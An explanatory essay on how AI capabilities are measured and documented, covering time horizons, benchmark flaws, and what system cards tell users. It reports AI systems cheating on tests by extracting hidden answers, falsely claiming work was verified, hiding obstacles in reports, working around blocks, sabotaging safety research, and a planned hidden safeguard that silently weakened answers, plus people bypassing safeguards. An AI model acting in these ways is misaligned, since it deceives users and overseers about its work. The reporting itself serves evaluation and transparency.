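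### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures models on a single scale, the time a task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how often it succeeds, and works out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the 50% time horizon, and it refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

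The time horizon is in effect a capability profile with one axis, and it resembles one of the 18 scales, which also grades questions by how long a competent person needs. But it combines length and difficulty, which the general-scales method keeps apart because ten simple additions take longer than one without demanding more mathematics. Still, users usually know roughly how long a job would take them, while few could grade how much abstraction it demands.

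The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person little more than a minute. Suppose a second system has the same 50% horizon, but its odds quadruple with each halving. Its 80% horizon is one hour. A user who saw only the 50% horizons could not tell that the second system is more reliable on short tasks.

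Whether the 50% or the 80% time horizon is more useful depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a programmer spends c minutes instructing the system and checking its work, catches every failure, and then does the failed tasks by hand. A task that takes t minutes by hand now takes c + (1 − p) × t minutes on average, where p is the success rate, which saves time whenever p is greater than c/t. With 20 minutes of instructing and checking and a 50% success rate, a two-hour task takes 80 minutes on average, so the 50% horizon is useful to this programmer. For someone who cannot recognise a failure, one bad result in five may be too many, and even the 80% horizon would then overstate the length of task that is safe to hand over.

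Both horizons come from software tasks, so they say little about refunds.

### Success rates from work

Two companies have published figures that are closer to ordinary jobs. In GDPval, a test OpenAI released in 2025, models produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations that would take a professional seven hours on average. According to Gizmodo, it has 30 tasks for each occupation, five of them public. Professionals from the same field rate the model's product as better than, as good as or worse than a human expert's, without knowing which is which. On the 220 public tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models, with 47.6% of its products rated at least as good as the expert's.

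This rate compares the system's work with an expert's, so it isn't a success rate in the clerk's sense. The work can lose and still be usable, or win and contain a mistake. The rate also varies with the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations, while GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Users can recognise the file type in advance, so it is a good candidate for a profile. But the tasks also differ between file types, and Gizmodo notes that Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, so the judges may have rewarded appearance.

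The breakdown by occupation is also uncertain because each occupation has few tasks. A model that matches the expert on three of an occupation's five public tasks has a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. Even matching the expert on 15 of 30 tasks gives an interval from 33% to 67%. These models are more than a year old, and their successors may have quite different profiles.

Anthropic's Economic Index is based on actual use. For the January 2026 edition, the company analysed a million conversations in its Claude app and a million exchanges through its programming interface, all from November 2025, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, a pattern METR also finds in its tests. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of that edition, reports a success rate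 of 66% for tasks that require a college education and says that Claude makes such tasks 12 times as fast.

The 12-fold speedup is less impressive once the 34% failure rate is included. If every failure were obvious and the user then did the task unaided, the average task would take 1/12 + 0.34 = 42% of the original time, compared with 8% if there were no failures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic roughly halved its forecasts of productivity growth after accounting for success rates.

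Two features of the data limit their use as a profile. People choose what to ask, an effect that Vafa and colleagues modelled, so the success rates could be too high for someone who tries a task that others have given up on. Success is also judged from a transcript, which rarely shows whether the result, such as a spreadsheet, worked when the person used it later.

Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), covers a week in February. According to PPC Land, it found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic adjusted for the type of task, the model and the country. A success rate therefore depends partly on the users, and a profile based on experienced staff will be too optimistic for a new clerk. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, which could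 eventually allow a breakdown by type of output.

### One model, two scores

The intervals above assume that the test measures the right thing. In 2026, three well-known measurements showed how much a result can depend on choices that a confidence interval doesn't account for.

A system's score can depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features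 OpenAI designed for the model. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

Those two runs also differed in reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works before it acts, but the harness mattered more. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% in the other. At low effort, it scored 98.0% and 17.5% respectively. With no reasoning effort, it still reached 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

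Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other harness to measure how well a model performs with its own maker's tools. The higher figure is more relevant to users whose product has those tools, while an integrator who builds a simpler product may get something closer to the lower one. The two kinds of score should not be mixed, but TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI had itself shown how large the harness's effect could be two months before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

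In the second case, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

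| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The first rule makes most sense for a user who wants the job done properly, because a trick that only satisfies the test is of no use to them. It may still underestimate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without one. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate in a user's own work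 could be higher or lower. A profile should therefore report the number of such cases separately and explain how they were counted in the score.

In the third case, the test itself was faulty. SWE-bench Pro asks models to make changes to real software projects and checks the results with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). A separate review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

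The faults push the score in different directions, so adding or subtracting a few points cannot correct it. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work. Others barely check the requested feature, so they accept incomplete work. Some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models now pass 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the whole set. Their success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if they passed every broken task, to 100%. The Wilson interval for the overall pass rate is only 77% to 83% because the sample is large, but it leaves out the uncertainty caused by broken tasks, which matters most.

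Some passes may not reflect coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An office with 50 refund cases can guard against most of these problems by reading every failure and many of the successes to check whether the system or the answer key was wrong.

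## Reading a system card for what a user needs

Most users will never score 200 cases of their own, so they depend on results the developer has published. For the leading models, many of those results are in the system card. Applying the six-item checklist to a card shows how much of it a user can act on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a good place to start because it covers ordinary work as well as risks. Anthropic published it on 9 June 2026 and revised it twice that month. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives its length as 319 pages. The two are the same underlying model, offered to vetted partners as Mythos 5 and to the general public as Fable 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a request triggers a classifier in the app, an older model, Claude Opus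 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user.

Suppose two people want to use Fable 5. One runs a small business and needs to translate a supplier's contract. The other is a programmer who wants to delegate changes to existing software.

### Translating a contract

The statement closest to the translator's question is on page 12, in a section on training data: "Output quality varies by language." This is true, but it doesn't name any languages, the size of the difference or the kind of output affected. Someone with a contract in Portuguese and someone with a contract in Yoruba would have to react in the same way, probably by trusting the system a little less. That could be a mistake for one of them, just as a general warning would have wrongly lowered the clerks' trust in the sorting.

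The figures come 287 pages later. Anthropic (2026) tested Mythos 5 on three sets of exam-style questions:

| Test | Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | 42, from French and German to Igbo and Chichewa | 93.2% |
| MILU | 10 Indian languages and English | 92.9% |
| INCLUDE | 44, with questions from regional exams | 90.5% |

Each figure is an average over all the languages in the test, so it hides the variation that page 12 warns about. The average for Global MMLU would be 93.2% if all 42 languages scored 93.2%, or if 37 scored 95% and five scored 80%. A reader with a contract in Igbo can't tell from the average which of these is closer to the truth.

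These tests also measure question answering rather than translation. Both require understanding Hungarian, but a translator must also carry every condition and exception over into another language. The table of contents lists no translation test. The examples of how Anthropic's staff use the model include one translation job, in which an engineer asked Claude to run a script that translated safety prompts into six languages. Anthropic describes how Claude dealt with an expired access key and tidied up the code, but doesn't say whether the translations were accurate.

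Some results on legal documents are relevant to the translator. The Legal Agent Benchmark, created by the legal AI company Harvey, gives a model a client's files and a short request like one a law firm partner would send to a junior colleague. Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the graders' criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 16.9% of tasks. The median task has 56 criteria, so a 92% success rate would leave four or five unmet. If the model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 56 only about 1% of the time. The misses must therefore be unevenly spread, with some documents perfect and others much worse than average, and a user who can't read the original contract has no way to tell which are which. Writing legal documents is different from translating them, so these figures don't estimate how many translations are wrong, but they are a reason to have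 the translation of an important contract checked.

Another result suggests how to prepare the file. OfficeQA Pro is a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. When Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, Mythos 5 answered 67.1% correctly. When Databricks, the company that made the test, supplied them as images, Fable 5 answered 57.9% correctly. The gap was larger for Opus 4.8, which scored 66.2% with text and 48.1% with images. Differences between the two companies' test software may explain part of these gaps, but a user with both a scan and a text file of a contract has some reason to upload the text. The result appears on page 289, in a section about Treasury bulletins, where few people with a contract to translate would look for advice.

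### Delegating code

The programmer gets much more from the card. Its pages on coding describe each test and usually state the settings. These are some of the results that Anthropic gives for Fable 5, the version the programmer would use:

| Test | The model's job | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | solve 500 problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable | 95% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | complete 89 jobs on the command line | 84.3% |
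| SWE-bench Pro | make larger changes across several files | 80% |
| CursorBench | do real tasks, inside the Cursor code editor | 72.9% |
| FrontierCode, Main | make changes that satisfy requirements set by the software's own maintainers | 48.8% |
| FrontierCode, Diamond | the same, on a subset where every model scores lower | 30.2% |

The success rate at "coding" therefore ranges from 30% to 95%, depending on the test. Two differences between the tests can help someone decide what to delegate. Larger changes tend to fail more often, and changes are less likely to pass when graders apply a maintainer's standards. FrontierCode is probably the closest to the programmer's situation, because the model gets one description of a problem and then works without help. But none of the tests divides its tasks into types that a programmer could recognise beforehand, such as fixing a date error or adding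 a button, so the table is only a rough capability profile. The SWE-bench Pro figure is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI found broken tasks in that test.

The Terminal-Bench result shows why it matters which version a figure covers. In 20.9% of the runs, Fable 5's classifiers were triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the job. Fable 5's score of 84.3% therefore comes from a mixture of two models, and falls between Mythos 5's 88.0% and Opus 4.8's 82.7%. A programmer whose work touches on security can expect performance closer to Opus 4.8's. For an integrator using Anthropic's main programming interface, a flagged request is refused unless they have set up a fallback.

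The most valuable pages for the programmer are in a chapter about catastrophic risk. Anthropic wanted to show that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers, so it collected 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff. It had Claude look through the transcripts for clear mistakes, then grouped the mistakes and published the counts for five groups.

| Mistake | Uses, of 886 | Share |
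|---|---|---|
| stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| ignored an instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| invented key details | 3 | 0.3% |

At these rates, a programmer who delegates 20 jobs a week would get an unverified guess almost every week and a false report of finished work about every three weeks.

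The examples also show which errors a user can see. In one, Claude changed a revenue report and told the user that it had verified the change from end to end. The report failed as soon as the user ran it, but anyone reading only Claude's summary would have missed the error. A quick check would not have been enough in another example, where Claude described a software release as healthy after checking for one kind of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 when the problem came to light.

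The true rates are probably higher than the table suggests. Anthropic told Claude to look for mistakes that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would not make, so the search excluded subtler failures. Claude may also overlook some errors when judging transcripts from its own model family. The staff know the model well and may give it better instructions than a new user would. The 95% interval for false reports, 1.1% to 2.9%, does not account for any of these factors.

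Anthropic also describes a few sessions of about average value, and even these contain false assurances. In the translation job, Claude presented its code as verified by that night's run, although it had changed the code after the run. The user had to press it to run the final version.

Results on Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, can help a user judge whether it is worth asking again after a failure. Fable 5 solved 55.6% of the 108 tasks in all three attempts and 68.5% in at least one. The outcome varied on only 14 tasks, so another attempt would rarely have helped. According to a note below the results, roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published, so the average success rate of 61.7% needs correcting. The impossible tasks would be about 27 of the 34 that Fable 5 never solved. On the remaining tasks, its success rate would be about 82%.

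### The checklist after both readings

The table sums up what the two users find in the parts of the card that deal with their work.

| Item | Translating a contract | Delegating code |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | None for translation, only exam questions averaged over many languages | 30% to 95%, depending on the test |
| Typical error | None for translation | Five kinds, with counts |
| Whether the error is visible | No information | Some examples: running the code exposes certain errors |
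| Cost of checking | No figure | No figure |
| Comparison with unaided work | None | No figures |
| Version and settings | Mythos 5, at maximum effort | Usually stated, but some figures are for Mythos 5 only |

The gap in the fifth row affects nearly everyone. Anthropic compares its models mainly with its earlier models and with those of OpenAI and Google, which helps users choose between products but not decide whether to use AI for a task at all. Anthropic does measure how much Claude speeds up its own staff, but it withholds most of the figures for competitive reasons. It says the gain is substantial on specific, well-scoped tasks and is mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement. That is good guidance on what to delegate, although the evidence is private.

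The test settings are the card's strongest point, but they also limit what the figures mean for ordinary users. Unless a section says otherwise, the Mythos 5 results are averages over five attempts at maximum reasoning effort. A user who keeps the app's default setting may get worse answers.

Both users would also have reason to read pages 139 to 155, where Anthropic's table of contents lists factual hallucinations, false premises, honesty in summaries of code, lazy investigation and overconfidence. These topics are close to the second and third items on the checklist. Anthropic puts them in its alignment assessment, which covers whether the model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions, so neither user would think to look there.

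### OpenAI's and Google's cards

Anthropic puts ordinary capabilities and risks in one document, whereas OpenAI largely separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, begins with the handling of harmful requests, resistance to attacks, and health. A section on hallucinations starts on page 19, and alignment and monitorability (how well people can follow the model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour) fill pages 20 to 70. The useful pages for the programmer are 26, which covers deception in coding, and 27, which covers the model's behaviour when a search tool is broken. The translator will find no heading that mentions languages in the first 70 pages.

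A user has to go to OpenAI's launch announcements for results on everyday work. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, about two cheaper models, has sections on professional work, factuality, coding and computer use. A reader therefore needs the system card for weaknesses and the announcement, which advertises the product, for strengths.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Much of its contents list concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, and "capabilities" in these headings means dangers that OpenAI tracks, not tasks that a user might delegate. But the overview includes a finding that matters to programmers. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The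 error resembles Claude's false reports of finished work and is hard to see for the same reason. The new models are therefore worse than an earlier one in a specific way, which people usually don't expect of a new version. Users can guard against this by asking what did not work and checking the result even when the report mentions no problems. The overview gives no rate for the error, but a section headed "Blocker Deception" covers the topic.

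*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), an outside review, compared the documentation of five leading models released in 2025. It found that Google's documents for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability, safety evaluations and the risks of frontier models. These subjects matter to an integrator or a regulator, but they would not help the translator decide. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, and their documentation may differ.

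Anthropic also publishes short summaries of its models on a separate website. It describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model released in September 2026, as strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and polished documents, slides and spreadsheets. Users can recognise these tasks in advance, which is harder to do with most benchmark tables. But the description includes no weaknesses or success rates, and the only text under "Benchmarked Capabilities" is a reference to section 8 of the full card.

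### How long the cards are and how developers spend the pages

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had 147 pages. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, less than a year later, had more than twice as many. The table compares how Anthropic divided the two cards, using the section headings to count pages.

| Subject | Sonnet 4.5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment assessment | 65 (44%) | 119 (37%) |
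| Tests for catastrophic risks, except cyber | 25 (17%) | 42 (13%) |
| Cyber | 14 (10%) | 12 (4%) |
| Safeguards and safety of agents | 16 (11%) | 29 (9%) |
| Welfare of the model | 9 (6%) | 34 (11%) |
| Ordinary capabilities | 0 | 56 (18%) |
| Everything else | 18 (12%) | 27 (8%) |

The newer, longer card is better for users in one respect, because it has 56 pages on ordinary capabilities. The older card had no section on these, so the translator and the programmer would have had to look for any success rates elsewhere in the card. Alignment still takes up the largest share of the newer card, and now includes honesty, which had its own five-page section in the Sonnet 4.5 card.

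*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the technology and governance newsletter Free Systems, reports about 476,000 words across 22 model cards and system cards from several developers. The system cards alone average about 30,700 words, so one takes just over two hours to read at 240 words a minute.

The length of system cards varies a good deal between developers. Campsie and colleagues found that Anthropic's cards were the longest on average and that GPT-6 Astra's was the longest of OpenAI's. They put the Astra card at 28,000 words on their website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, so OpenAI's longest card is shorter than the average for all system cards.

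System cards are long, and Campsie and colleagues also found them hard to compare, because developers choose different tests or run the same test with different settings. Cards report anywhere from a handful of measurements to dozens. Several well-known tests have become so easy for the best models that small differences in score mean little. A user who reads two cards in full may still not know which model is better at a particular job.

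Free Systems responded by condensing the evidence for each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon trading card. The deck covers 28 models from nine developers. Astra's card has an overall capability rating of 99, a few benchmark scores, and a short description. According to Free Systems, the model excels at advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games but still leaves substantial work unfinished in tests on business processes. That sentence is a small capability profile in plain words that an office manager could use. The overall rating of 99 has the same fault as the clerk's 70%. The card also gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9, but omits the 62.7% from the standard harness. The deck makes differences between models easier to explore, as Free Systems intended, but fitting the evidence onto cards meant leaving out details such as the test settings.

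A summary can also contradict the chapter it summarises. Anthropic's list of corrections shows that the executive summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card originally rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the detailed chapter rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after publication. For the 5.1 versions of both models, Anthropic has raised the rating itself from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

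### What the length is for

Developers have good reason to write long cards, since users are not the main audience. Anthropic says its safety policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The card sets out how the new model changes the company's latest risk assessment. A safety researcher who wants to check that assessment needs the methods, the failed tests and the doubtful results, most of which a short document would leave out.

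Outside testers want more information. METR examined Mythos 5 before its release and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate large research projects lasting several weeks. In the excerpt that Anthropic printed, METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in the same card that its testers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours. Findings like these are easier to leave out of a document that has to be short. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi similarly says that much of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong, even if it looks exactly as a reader would expect.

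The most detailed outside review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card depended on that detail. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS assessed the documents rather than the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results.

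Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that the public programming interface does not offer. Anthropic acknowledges some of these cases, such as questions in a test called Humanity's Last Exam that took the model longer than the one hour the public interface allows. This matters to users as well as to scientists, because customers who cannot get those settings cannot get that performance either. Anthropic was also unable to reproduce the scores that the maker of GDP.pdf, a test with long professional documents, had measured, and its own runs scored lower.

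The CAISS researchers also criticise how Anthropic presents results that got worse. According to Simula, the card discloses these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Self-harm is the clearest example for a user. Anthropic opens the relevant paragraph of its executive summary by saying that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones on such topics. Two sentences later, it acknowledges some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its own app. This detail matters to integrators because a different product built on the same model would not automatically get the fix.

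Simula also reports that the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. In what appears to be the same test, Anthropic says, the testers started the model partway through a task in which it had already begun to undermine the research, then measured whether it continued. Anthropic therefore does not consider the result actively dangerous. The increase is still worrying, but it does not mean that a user's ordinary work is seven times more likely to be sabotaged.

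CAISS found similar limits on reproducing results across the industry, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. Its criticisms specific to Anthropic include that the company left out some details about contaminated training data that earlier cards contained, and did not explicitly tell users that a safeguard reduced the model's performance.

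### The wider record

Most models come from much smaller organisations, which publish far shorter documents. Many of these documents are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards from the site. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues followed their approach with 100 cards, grading how fully each one covered 11 subjects.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and roughly 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. Mitchell and colleagues included unsuitable uses in the original model card, and someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs that information more than details of its architecture. Even a careful reader may struggle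 to find it, because the cards put usage information under 97 different section names.

Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring system and applied it to 50 models. Software searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models vote on whether each subject is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Hallucinations were among the largest gaps in the documentation. Each model could earn four points for covering them, and together the models lost 124 of the 200 available. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% of the total possible score, while most developers scored below 60%.

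The good result for xAI is surprising, because Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as xAI's first model with extensive documentation. The two judgements may be compatible, because Mamirov and colleagues gather information from many public sources, including blog posts, and reward specific information on each subject rather than length. The votes of three language models are also weaker evidence than a careful human reading.

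The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed major developers partly on information they supplied directly. According to Mamirov and colleagues, this makes the Index detailed and accurate for the models it covers, but dependent on the developers' cooperation. Their own system, by contrast, uses only information that an ordinary reader could find.

A card can score high for transparency without being useful to the translator or the programmer. Mamirov and colleagues award up to five points for describing a model's main intended uses, three for unsuitable uses and four for hallucinations. They designed their scoring system for oversight, so 60 of the 100 points go to three broad areas: safety evaluation (which includes hallucinations), critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and the model's data. They award no points for showing how often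 the model succeeds at a task a user might give it.

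## Getting information from the card to the user

No developer appears to have published figures on how many people open a system card or how far they read. The nearest evidence comes from small studies in which researchers showed people a card and asked for their views. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, part of a 2022 guide to writing model cards, eight people, including a lawyer, two machine learning engineers and an executive assistant, ranked the sections of a card by which they would read first. They put bias, risks and limitations second. But their ranking was close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, so it may reflect that order more than their interests.

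An average system card takes about two hours to read, so most users probably never read one. They could ask an AI system to summarise it, but this does not always work. thezvi could not ask Fable 5 about its own card, apparently because the subject matter triggered its classifiers, so he had to use Opus 4.8 instead. A card can also help people who never open it, if somebody else reads it and warns them or changes the product they use.

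### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that Fable 5 would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the infrastructure to train a model across many computers. Unlike the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, this one would be hidden from the user, and Fable 5 would still answer. Anthropic said it might alter the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (with "steering vectors"), or retrain a small part of the model.

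Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own requests affected could have been much larger. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they were heavy users and sent 3%, the figure would have been 1%. For users at these organisations, the card's published scores would no longer have described the system they were using, and they would have had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

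The next day, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog and credited Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such an intervention. Many AI researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours of announcing it. In a statement that thezvi quotes, the company called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

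Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. In the apps, requests about frontier model development now trigger a visible switch to an Opus model, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do. Integrators who use the main programming interface receive a reason category with each refusal, or a record of the switch if they have opted in to an automatic fallback. People using an integrator's product will learn about the switch only if the integrator tells them. The changelog records the change to the safeguard, but the section itself describes only the new version. The original wording is still available in Willison's and thezvi's posts.

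Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can test which requests trigger a visible one, so a visible safeguard has to cover more ground and will stop more harmless requests. One user whom thezvi quotes claimed, perhaps jokingly, to get past it by never using the word "improve". Thezvi estimates that something like 5% of a typical user's requests trigger Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. He still prefers the visible version, because a hidden one makes people suspicious far beyond the few requests it affects. Anyone who received an odd answer about machine learning could wonder whether it was sabotage, and that suspicion leads to under-reliance. He also points out that every AI company restrains its models in ways that users cannot see. The Fable 5 policy went further, because users would have received deliberately poorer work that looked like the model's best effort.

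The card did not inform the people the policy affected, because someone in the middle of building a training system is unlikely to consult a 319-page report to find out why an answer was poor. But it did put the policy on the public record, and other people then acted on the users' behalf. Without the passage describing it, Ready and Willison would have had nothing to object to, and users would probably have no notice today.

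The passage was explicit and included a figure, which helped. People who read system cards closely tend to work on AI or write for those who do, so many of them had a personal interest in this restriction. Users with other problems may not find such advocates. For example, the card's remark about quality in different languages is vague, so critics have little to dispute, and few expert readers are likely to need a contract translated from Yoruba.

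Expert readers also advise users directly. thezvi begins his review with four reasons not to use Fable 5 for a given job: it is slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, other models are still better at some tasks, its safeguards block some subjects, and users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This is closer to what a user needs than the card's summary, which is mostly about risks. He says he skips matters that have changed little since earlier cards. That suits his regular readers, but someone new to Claude could miss a long-standing weakness.

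### A card that integrators can act on

OpenAI (2026) published a card with a narrower purpose, dated 16 November 2026, for a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be child sexual abuse material, including images that no one has identified before. Its contents list includes performance by demographic group, the meaning of precision in live use, integration into a child safety system, and known limitations. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free, but they have to choose the threshold score above which an image goes to a human reviewer.

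That choice depends on recall, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so reviewers find more abuse but also look at more harmless images.

El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts from OpenAI's classifier in a test on images from live services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI found that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing system while catching about as many abusive ones. The flagged images were also about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from the previous result, because catching the same number with 52% as many alerts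 makes each alert about 1/0.52 = 1.9 times as likely to be right.

An integrator should not expect 72% on its own platform. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from an organisation that makes free safety tools, notes that the card explains why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set. The main reason is arithmetic. If s is the share of images that are abusive, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flags, then

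precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, of which 100 are abusive. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless images flagged | Abusive images caught | Images to review | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| middle | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | 1,085 | 7.8% |
| high | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 170 | 41% |

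A team that can review 1,500 images a day should choose the middle threshold. The high threshold would save about 900 reviews but miss 15 more abusive images. The middle threshold would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the images were abusive, and a team that used that figure to plan its staffing would have far too few reviewers.

The card also gives recall by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, a platform that relied on the classifier alone would protect Black children much less well than other children. An integrator that knows this can lower the threshold for all images and pay for more reviewers,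 or add checks that don't depend on the classifier, such as user reports. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

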